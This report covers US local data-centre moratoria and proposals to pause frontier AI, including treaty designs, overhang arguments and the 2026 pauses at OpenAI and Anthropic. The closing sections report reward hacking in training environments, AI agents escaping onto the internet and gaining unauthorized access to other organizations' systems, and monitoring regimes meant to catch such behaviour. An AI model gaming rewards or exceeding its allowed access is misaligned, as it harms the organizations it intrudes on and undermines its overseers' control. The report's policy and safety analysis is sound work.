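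*Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that the DIGS lab, a research group affiliated with the University of Virginia, had reviewed more than 300 local moratoria in force in 45 states by early November 2026. Adoption peaked that summer, with 73 new moratoria in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, then slowed to 28 in September. The most common length among the 126 moratoria in the lab's database was one year. News From The States reported that Huron County, Michigan, chose three years, and that two Illinois cities, Bloomington and Normal, chose six months.

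Other counts differ widely. The National League of Cities found that at least 76 local governments had tried to adopt a moratorium or a permanent ban (Route Fifty, *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*, 2026). *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) counted 222 communities in April, but that figure includes halts on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage.

None of these figures shows how often moratoria lapse. The *Moratorium Nation* dataset puts halts that expired in the same category as halts that new rules replaced. The places described below are not a representative sample either, because a vote to extend a moratorium makes local news, while a lapse can go unnoticed.

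### DeKalb County, Georgia

DeKalb County, in the Atlanta area, had no process for approving data centres when developers became interested in the county, according to county commissioner Ted Terry. In July 2025 the commission halted new and expanded data centres in the parts of the county outside its cities so that planning staff could write rules. It has since extended the halt four times.

The first extension, on 14 October 2025, lasted until 16 December. It was meant to give staff time to finish the draft and the public time to comment on it, according to Citizen Portal's *DeKalb commissioners extend moratorium on new data centers to Dec. 16* (2025). By November a county planning official had told commissioners they could extend the moratorium again at their December meeting, the local blog PRISM DeKalb (2025) reported.

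In December the staff had draft rules and proposed extending the moratorium by a little over three months, to 26 March 2026 (DeKalb County, *A Resolution Declaring a Moratorium on the Acceptance of Applications*, 2025). Terry wanted a year, to allow time to study the effects on health and the environment, but lost 4–3. The commissioners then agreed unanimously on six months. They planned to consider the rules on 27 January, and Terry said that if the rules passed, there would be little reason to keep the moratorium for the other five months (AJC, *DeKalb extends data center moratorium 6 months*, 2025).

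In January, DeKalb County's commissioners postponed their vote on data-centre rules until 12 May. Commissioner Robert Patrick had urged the board to wait until the state legislature's session ended, because lawmakers might pass their own rules, according to PRISM DeKalb's *DeKalb County delays data-center rules vote until May 12* (2026).

On 9 June, two weeks before the moratorium was due to end, the county still had no rules. Terry proposed another year and a colleague proposed nine months. The county attorney advised the board to listen to the planning staff about how much time they needed. The commissioners extended the moratorium by 100 days, to 30 September, according to WABE's *DeKalb County Commission extends data center moratorium* (2026). WSB-TV's *DeKalb County extends data center moratorium another 100 days* (2026) reported the vote as 5–2.

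The fourth draft reached the board on 23 June. According to DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment*, it would have:

- confined the largest data centres to industrial land and capped each campus at a million square feet;
- required cooling systems that recirculate water or otherwise reduce its use;
- made developers submit studies of noise, water and energy use.

At least a dozen residents spoke against the draft and nobody spoke for it. Some complained that the county had published it less than a week earlier, and others wanted no data centres at all. Commissioner LaDena Bolton argued that the county's code did not mention data centres, and that "in order to say no to a data center, we have to define them". The board first deferred the decision to August, but later that day it rejected the draft unanimously, according to *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate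 data centers* (Williams, 2026).

In July the commissioners voted 6–1 to extend the moratorium through March 2027. Terry, who had repeatedly asked for longer terms, voted against. He objected that the county chief executive's office would study the effects of data centres instead of the independent body residents had asked for. By then the county had held nine public hearings, according to WABE's *DeKalb extends data center moratorium to 2027 amid regulatory debate*.

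If it runs to that date, the moratorium will have lasted about twenty months, although no extension added much more than six. The staff wrote rules within the first six months, but the county had not agreed on whether to allow large data centres at all, and more time for drafting could not resolve that. The later extensions therefore had new purposes: to wait for the state, to revise the draft and finally to carry out the kind of study that the board had declined to wait for in December.

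The residents who defeated the draft lost nothing immediately, because the moratorium was still in force and most commissioners were willing to extend it. Their position resembles that of the California civil liberties groups that preferred no rules on facial recognition to weak ones. But the residents depend on the commissioners continuing to vote for extensions, because if the moratorium lapsed, developers could apply without facing any of the limits in the rejected draft.

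### Other extensions

Cherokee County, also near Atlanta, adopted a 30-day moratorium in July 2026. Commissioners said at the time that they expected to extend it in August, and they did, so the first end date was a poor guide to how long the halt would last. The county had no data centre ordinance and no pending applications, according to WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026).

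The Baltimore County Council in Maryland extended its data centre moratorium by a year on 22 September 2026 (Bansil, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*, 2026). The proposal before the council was to continue it through the end of 2027 (CBS News, *Baltimore County to vote on extending data center moratorium until December 2027*, 2026).

Lake County, Florida, and Charlotte, North Carolina, both extended their moratoria with their state legislatures in mind. Lake County's new term runs past the next legislative session. A statement issued after the vote raised the concern that the state might limit communities' power to decide where data centres go. Its author wanted a total ban but acknowledged that most commissioners preferred a moratorium for now (WFTV, *Lake County extends data center moratorium through June 2027*, 2026).

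Charlotte's council voted unanimously to extend its moratorium on new data centres for another year, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). It wanted to know whether the state would change local governments' powers, regulate data centres itself or pass a two-year statewide moratorium. Members supported the extension even though some passed on complaints from labour unions that the moratorium was reducing their work, and others hoped that data centres would eventually bring jobs. Waiting is sensible if the state might soon override local rules. But the legislature doesn't have to act before the city's moratorium expires, so the council could face the same choice again in a year.

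Bulloch County, in south-east Georgia, extended its moratorium in May 2026 to research the effects of data centres and update its rules (Georgia CEO, *Bulloch County Extends Data Center Moratorium as Leaders Consider Zoning Changes*, 2026). On 1 September commissioners voted 4–3, with the chairman breaking the tie, to reject a zoning change that would have kept data centres out permanently (Statesboro Herald, *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair’s tiebreaker, kills proposal*, 2026). The moratorium stayed in force and was due to expire on 31 December. On 1 December only three commissioners attended, the minimum for a valid vote, and all three voted to extend it (Statesboro Herald, *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months*, 2026). The extension let the county keep data centres out without settling whether to ban them permanently.

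| Place | Decision in 2026 | Vote | Time added | New end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee County, Georgia | 18 August | Unanimous | 180 days | February 2027 |
| Baltimore County, Maryland | 22 September | Approved | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | 26 October | Unanimous | 1 year | October 2027 or later |
| Lake County, Florida | 27 October | Approved | 6 months | June 2027 |
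| Bulloch County, Georgia | 1 December | 3–0 | 6 months | June 2027 |

### Rules before the deadline in Athens-Clarke County

On 3 March 2026, the mayor and commissioners of Athens-Clarke County, Georgia, extended the county's data centre moratorium to 5 June and held back a set of zoning amendments. They adopted the amendments on 7 April, almost two months before the moratorium was due to expire, according to Grady Newsource's *Concerned resident speaks at Athens-Clarke County Planning Commission*.

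They considered the rules incomplete, and in the same vote told the planning commission to draft several more, including limits on size and clustering, plans for energy and water use, and a requirement to plan for a data centre's closure. They also wanted every data centre to be at least 500 feet from its property line.

DeKalb's commissioners had a similar choice in June and rejected their draft outright. The Athens-Clarke approach secures some protection by the deadline, even if the stricter rules are late. But once the moratorium ends, a developer may be able to apply under the first set of rules before the stricter ones are ready.

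### How long a temporary halt may last

Federal law sets no maximum length for a moratorium. The leading case is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2002. A regional agency had stopped building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months, under two consecutive moratoria, while it prepared a land-use plan. The Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take, and landowners argued that a halt on all building automatically counted as a taking for as long as it lasted.

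The Court disagreed, 6–3. It held that judges must weigh all the circumstances of each case, and that a moratorium's length is important but not decisive. The majority suggested that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve special scepticism, but declined to treat every one that long as unconstitutional.

DeKalb's twenty months would be well short of the Tahoe total, but the county could still face a lawsuit, because a court would look at more than the length. A data centre moratorium is easier to defend than the Tahoe halts in one respect, because it usually blocks only one use of the land. In November 2025 DeKalb had a pending proposal for data centres on 94 acres at Ellenwood. The existing zoning would have allowed 204 detached houses and 63 townhouses there, PRISM DeKalb reported. An owner who can still build houses would find it harder to show that the county has taken the property.

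State law can be much stricter. California caps land-use moratoria of this kind at about two years. North Carolina's planning statute requires an ordinance that imposes a moratorium to include an end date and a schedule of steps the local government will take to address the underlying problem. The government may extend the moratorium only if it has taken all the reasonable and feasible steps it promised and new facts or conditions justify more time.

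Jackson County, in western North Carolina, shows what such steps might be. Its commissioners adopted a one-year moratorium on 18 August 2026. The planning director said the county would hold public hearings, bring in at least one developer or industry expert and examine how other communities in the state handle data centres (Perri, 2026, *Jackson implements data center moratorium*). Commissioners can control whether the county takes these steps, so the steps are a fairer test than the outcome of a legislative vote.

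It is less clear whether Charlotte's extension complies with this statute. A developer could argue that waiting for the state is not one of the steps the city promised to take. The city could reply that the proposed state legislation is a new fact. Much would depend on what the city promised in its first ordinance and how much of that it had done by October.

In some places officials doubt that they can impose even a first moratorium. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to impose one after hearing concerns about their legal authority, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026).

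### What developers did

More than 300 local moratoria had delayed only three known projects, with a combined demand of 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The industry expected to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027 alone.

One reason is that many communities act before anyone proposes a data centre. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes this trend. Cherokee County, for example, had no applications to delay. Jackson County's planning director thought it wise to act early, because tightening the rules after a data centre arrives raises legal questions about the existing site.

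The count of delayed projects probably understates the effect of the moratoria, because it leaves out developers who saw or expected a moratorium and chose another county without applying. There may have been few such developers, since some of these places may never have attracted any interest. Records of the sites that developers considered and rejected would help show how many there were, but companies have little reason to publish them.

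Developers that had already applied are easier to track. The Ellenwood proposal covered three data centres with a total of 1.06 million square feet, slightly more than DeKalb's rejected draft would have allowed on one campus. Planning staff recommended refusal. In November 2025 commissioners postponed their decision to January, and one of them, Nicole Massiah, did not want to vote on any application until the county had rules. Under the staff's draft resolution that December, the county would neither grant nor deny permits during the moratorium. This can be worse for an applicant than a refusal, which frees the company to appeal or look elsewhere.

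North Carolina's statute generally exempts projects that already have a building permit, so a developer there has a reason to apply early if a moratorium seems likely. Developers can also go to court. Bommarito noted in April that litigation was under way in several places, and that state legislatures were considering bills to authorize or override local halts.

### Statewide and federal moratoria

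States have been more hesitant than counties. In early 2026, legislators in several states introduced moratorium bills. The bills in New Hampshire, New York, Oklahoma and Vermont would also have required state agencies to study the effects of data centres. A South Dakota committee shelved one bill, and Michigan's governor opposed any attempt to block development, according to News From The States (2026).

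New York then became the first state to impose a moratorium, which applies to new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that governors and lawmakers in other states were still reluctant to follow by August.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 25 March 2026 to halt construction of new data centres nationwide, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House in June. The halt would last until Congress passed legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

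Unlike most of the local moratoria, this pause would be conditional and would continue if Congress did nothing. The condition concerns AI as a whole, so even a data centre with ample power and water and no neighbours would have to wait until it was met.

In 2026 Congress passed a law intended to speed up building, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December. It streamlines federal permits for infrastructure. Hunter points out that data centres don't usually need federal permits, so state and local governments will still make most of the decisions about them.

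## Proposals to pause advanced AI: six months, until a condition is met, or indefinitely

Senator Sanders's bill would stop companies from building data centres because of the AI they might develop there, while other proposals would stop the development itself. Since March 2023, researchers and campaigners have called for pauses lasting six months, five years, until scientists agree that the technology is safe, or indefinitely. Some would cover new frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Others would cover superintelligence, AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

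### The six-month letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people had signed it by September.

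During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were also to work with policymakers to create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm and publicly fund safety research. If the companies did not pause quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

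The letter set six months as the minimum length of the pause, but did not specify who would judge the protocols or whether training should resume if they were unfinished. Nine days later, the institute conceded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the wider governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that the companies would use the time to coordinate and that a pause would help channel political will.

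The institute cited the Asilomar conference as a precedent, but the biologists who signed the 1974 letter were delaying experiments in their own field. The institute's staff wrote the 2023 letter after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the pause they called for depended on companies that had not written the letter.

The companies did not pause. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute pointed to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said that no new laws had passed and that nobody had found a way to stop language models from making things up. The episode shows how little legislators finished in six months, even with unusual public attention. It doesn't show what the companies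 could have achieved during a six-month pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, declined to sign the letter but was glad at the time that it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he says he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about future AI. The institute no longer asks for a six-month pause. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls at the United Nations in September 2026 for pacing and coordination, but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

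### Halts with no end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought six months was far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, also from March 2023, he wrote that a moratorium on large training runs "needs to be indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions. He argued that people usually learn from a mistake and try again, but that nobody would survive a mistake with advanced AI.

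Yudkowsky has not softened his position since. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that got out of OpenAI's systems onto the internet and began hacking other companies in July 2026. But the halt he wants now has legal terms, set out in a draft treaty on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares. *Article XV* gives the treaty "unlimited duration" while allowing countries to withdraw.

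In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A year later it had about 134,000 signatures. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the prohibition should not end until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The signatories are proposing a conditional pause, but they leave open whether governments would have to lift the prohibition once both conditions were met.

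Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should ban superintelligent AI now, without waiting for such a consensus or another warning shot.

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They measure training by the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, and inspectors would have to approve those above 10^22. The upper limit is about a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, had needed. The terms that decide how the halt could end are these:

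- The agreement has unlimited duration.
- An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, holds a review conference every three years. It can amend the agreement only by consensus.
- The head of a technical body can change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.
- A country may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must first give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making them.
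- Other countries may still act against a country that has left, as a last resort by military force, if it tries to build superintelligence.

Either the United States or China could therefore keep the limits in place by refusing to change them, much as a minority can preserve the whaling moratorium. Withdrawing is a poor way to escape the limits, since a country that leaves to resume training has to surrender the chips it would train on. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a way to gain time for research into safe design.

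The draft contains no test for lifting the halt. In a 2026 conference paper of the same title, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues suggest several: an alignment research field with years of success at making AI pursue the goals people intend, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. They think meeting these tests could take decades. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

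### A fixed term, or a pause while governments negotiate

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how earlier agreements on weapons and the environment end, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None contained specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit terms concern countries that want to leave early.

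Finke proposes a five-year limit on training, during which a new organization would write the conditions for relaxing it. If the countries could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A country could leave with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The limit lapses unless the countries agree on conditions or an extension, which is the reverse of MIRI's default. A country that wanted the limit to end could therefore reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of countries decide if agreement among all of them looks too unlikely.

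The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the pause to come before the agreement. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote on 1 December that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States should then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown, with MIRI's draft as one model. Development should resume only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

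Lifland gives no deadline for the talks and does not say who would declare that they had failed. An American government tired of the pause could end it by deciding that China was not serious. Lifland was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

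A single company could use a similar design. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a company that stops its frontier training, moves the staff who worked on it to safety and product work, and resumes if others don't follow. He admits this is harder than it sounds, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions.

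| Proposal | What it would halt | When it would end | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | After at least six months | Not stated |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | New large training runs | No end given | Halt continues |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not before scientific consensus and public support | Halt continues |
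| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | When the United States and China agree | Halt continues |
| Finke, July 2026 | Training above a set limit | After five years, or seven with an extension | Limit lapses |
| Lifland, December 2026 | AI research and development | When a treaty replaces it or talks fail | Not stated |

### What a short pause can achieve

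In 2023, a group of people who all thought AI was dangerous held an online debate about pausing it. Scott Alexander reports in *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten) that the organizers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter calling for one. One reason was that companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause might not delay them. Another was that researchers learn more about controlling advanced AI when they have advanced models to study.

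Some participants preferred to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous, and to make it as long as the lead over less careful rivals allowed. If that lead were two years, a pause of slightly under two years would give researchers the most time without letting a rival get ahead. But nobody knows when that moment will come or how large the lead will be. Finke puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would require many years of slowdown, and that the United States probably can't do it alone.

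How much time a pause gains also depends on what it covers. Lifland's group estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model.) If a company instead waited 14 days before using each new model in its AI research, throughout the period of rapid progress, the group expects that the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, but the difference between them is still informative, because researchers can work around a delay to one training run, while the waiting period slows the research itself.

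### The overhang

A pause can also make later progress more abrupt, because means of progress such as faster chips can build up unused and then be used all at once when the pause ends. This buildup is called an overhang.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on each training run, and the price of computing power halves every two years. If $100 million buys 100 units of computing power today, it will buy about 141 units after one year, 200 after two, 283 after three and 400 after four. If training continues, the company trains a new model each year with about 1.4 times the computing power of the last, and if one of them behaves badly, it can investigate before going further.

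If a government halts training for four years but lets chipmakers carry on, $100 million buys 400 units when the pause ends, and the company can go from 100 to 400 in a single step. The 400-unit model arrives about when it would have without the pause, but nobody has built or studied the models in between. Alexander thought this sudden progress was more dangerous than gradual progress.

Better training methods would make the jump larger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, each unit of computation would do as much as 81 units do today, and the fourfold jump would become 324-fold. After six months the combined jump would be only about twofold, so the overhang is a much weaker objection to a short pause than to a long one.

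The example may overstate the danger. Researchers would probably improve their methods more slowly without large models to test them on, though Alexander expected this effect to be very slight. Governments could also lift the limit in steps, as Finke suggests. In the example, they might allow 200 units in the first year after the pause and 400 in the second. Discussing MIRI's draft under the post *New report*, one commenter similarly argued that people who can choose to pause for thirty years can also choose a slow restart, unless the situation has changed too much by then. This argument is strongest when the countries end the pause together. If an agreement lapses because they have fallen out, each has a strong reason to use everything it has saved up.

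Another answer is to prevent the overhang from forming. MIRI's draft would restrict research into faster AI chips and more efficient training, and would halt chip production wherever inspectors could not track the output. The company in the example could then still buy only about 100 units when the pause ended.

But monitored factories could keep making existing kinds of chip, so the world's total computing power would still grow. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they want people to be able to keep using today's AI. They concede that a country with large stocks of chips could break the agreement quickly, whereas if governments dismantled the chips and factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more.

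A looser pause would let more progress build up before it ends. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests a temporary halt in which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers until the government has rules for resuming development. The group expects that companies might prepare training data in advance and would keep making their models cheaper to run.

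### How long an indefinite pause could last

In the 2023 debate, the researcher Matthew Barnett warned that people who wanted a short pause might not be able to end it. According to Alexander, he pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests, and to regulators so strict that they practically stopped new nuclear plants for decades. Barnett did not see how anyone could prove an advanced AI system safe, so he expected governments to keep extending the pause. The overhang would make the pause even harder to end, because governments would be more afraid to allow a larger likely jump.

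Barnett thought such a pause would eventually collapse and release the overhang, or else need increasingly harsh enforcement. MIRI's own proposal helps to explain why. It would require inspectors to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which are widely used for AI. Scher and colleagues say that if training methods kept improving threefold a year, this threshold would have to shrink at the same rate. It would fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, less than one after three and a fifth of a chip after four. MIRI says that most home computers have between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity.

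This is MIRI's main reason for restricting research as well as training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the restriction would require monitoring only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, which is far easier than monitoring every home computer. But it would have to work almost perfectly for decades, since a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

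Alexander doubted that any of this would lead to a world dictatorship. He argued that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or they don't work, and that the public would stop supporting a ban that applied to their laptops. He used a forecasting tool that predicted transformative AI in 2040, and even drastic limits on computing power delayed it only to 2070. He was still somewhat worried, because California has prevented most new housing without a police state.

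David Manheim, a policy researcher who supports a moratorium, did not believe countries would keep a policy once they agreed it had become irrelevant. The state nuclear bans suggest that repeal can take a long time, since several states repealed theirs only after decades. Barnett did persuade Manheim that restrictions could delay advanced AI by ten years, which Manheim had thought less likely and regarded as good news.

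Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse powers to inspect data centres and track researchers. They think having no halt is worse, because a private company might then build superintelligence controlled by one to ten people. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly close. If it is fifty years away, people would be accepting the risk of abuse now for protection they don't yet need.

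People also disagree about what the world would lose by waiting. In 2023 Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. But he thought that without AI there was more than a 50% chance of catastrophe or steep decline within a century, from causes such as engineered diseases. He therefore favoured short, carefully designed pauses over a permanent one. By November 2026 he had written an essay arguing against pauses by a single company. Irving accuses him of attacking a weak version of the idea.

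### Who decides that AI is safe enough

A conditional pause needs no fixed length, but someone has to judge whether the condition has been met. The October 2025 statement does not say who would do this or define a broad consensus, and scientists already disagree about the risks. Public support is easier to measure. The institute's own poll found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. But the statement does not say how much support would be enough, or in which countries.

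Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected most to waiting until superintelligence was "proven safe". According to Mowshowitz, Ball did not see how existing research could continue under such a rule, and said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply called for never building superintelligence. Mowshowitz agrees that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with other technologies.

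Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied that campaigners could rightly demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out. Tegmark's defence is reasonable for a statement of principle, but a government that adopted the prohibition would need the definitions on the first day, because companies would ask which projects they had to stop.

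Finke considers several tests that a treaty could use to decide when to relax its limits. Countries could ask a council of experts how likely a catastrophe is, but they might reject its answer because they worry about different things or will accept more risk. A narrower test would be whether determined attackers can make a model produce harmful material. In one trial Finke describes, attackers spent 3,000 hours on a well-defended system, and no one broke through in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

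Another possible test is a long period without serious AI accidents. Finke points out that someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident on purpose, and that a good record with restricted AI is weak evidence of what would happen without the restrictions. Companies would try to pass any test whether or not their systems were safe. Finke considers progress in safety research and preparedness the most accurate kind of condition, but harder to verify than a date.

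In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposed a numerical test. Outside assessors with full access to each company would estimate the risk, and the government would set a maximum. The group's illustrative figure was about a 1% chance per month, per company, of AI permanently taking control from humanity. It called this enormously high, and compared it with the limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft, one in a billion per hour of flight. It chose the figure as roughly what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. It also expected companies to press the assessors for favourable results. That summer the group considered this the ideal system if governments could run it well. By December, Lifland was arguing against relying on such safety assessments for now and in favour of limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research.

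### A body that can revise the pause

Manheim would address these difficulties by creating an institution first and letting it settle the details. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), he warned that "a fixed policy will be quickly outpaced by technology changes". He considered a six-month pause neither necessary nor sufficient. He wanted an international regulator that could ban dangerous kinds of model indefinitely, then relax the rules for each kind as safety experts came to agree about it. A narrow medical model might become legal years before a general-purpose one.

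He also suggested a way to force governments to build this regulator. Every country would at once pass a law banning, from 2025, any system larger than GPT-4 that an international body had not reviewed. Governments that wanted their companies to continue would have had to create the body in time. Countries did not pass such laws, and 2025 began without such a regulator. If they had passed the laws but failed to agree on the regulator, the ban would have begun anyway, with nobody able to grant an exception.

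Alexander thought regulators fail predictably, by preventing good things along with bad ones. He argued that American drug regulators keep most medicines safe but make approval so expensive that few new ones reach patients. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might gladly accept an equally cautious AI regulator, but someone who expects it mainly to improve medicine would not.

MIRI's draft includes much of what Manheim asked for. Its technical body can test new models, propose new limits and authorize exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But either the United States or China can veto the body's decisions. Either government could keep the current limit even if the body found that training had become safe at ten times that level. If the body found that the limit was ten times too high, it could lower it, but either government could prevent the reduction from lasting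 more than thirty days.

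## Pauses in AI training at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, each stopped part of their AI training for a few weeks to make the training safer. In November Anthropic also postponed its next large training run until at least January 2027. The companies chose what to stop, without a government order, and could restart it when they judged that they had done enough.

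The summer pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training after pretraining. A model attempts tasks in a prepared computing environment, and a scoring system rewards good results. If the environment has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it, for example by getting a high score without completing the task.

OpenAI's internal safety policy already committed it to pause development of a model that reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Firstpost reported that Anthropic had given up a similar commitment earlier in the year. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that promising to act alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

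### The employees' letter

In July 2026 both companies disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during tests. On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 people signed it, while the software developer Simon Willison gives the total as 1,324. The signatories included Kaplan, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

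The letter asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). They acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

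Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the frontier companies had settled on "pacing" as a milder word than "pause". The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a set level of capability are developed, in a given country or worldwide. Anthropic also uses it for a single company's decisions to put safety ahead of speed.

Both companies announced pauses within five weeks of the letter. The incidents are a more likely cause than the letter, since OpenAI began halting work immediately after its own incident. Nolan reported, however, that some people in the industry credited the letter.

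### OpenAI's two weeks

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause had already ended. Forlini reported that this was the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after its July incident, the company stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the halted work case by case to decide what could resume. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

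OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research environments better, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. The new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

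Two parts of the work did not resume after the two weeks:

- OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs and gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended.
- On 7 August it had decided that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Much of the work on Astra had to wait until OpenAI moved it to more secure systems, with safety research moving first. Some training of the model already met the stricter standard and could go ahead.

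The condition for resuming most of the paused work was fairly easy to judge, because engineers can check whether a system is cut off from the internet and whether the monitoring is running. The condition for the largest run was much vaguer. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning that the model would pursue the goals its developers intended, but did not say how much would be enough. It set no date for the run and named no outside body that would have to approve it.

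### Anthropic's several weeks

Anthropic disclosed its pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For several weeks, it had stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments to train unreleased models. The pause did not cover lower-risk environments. Anthropic had also halted outside organizations' cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly halted its own.

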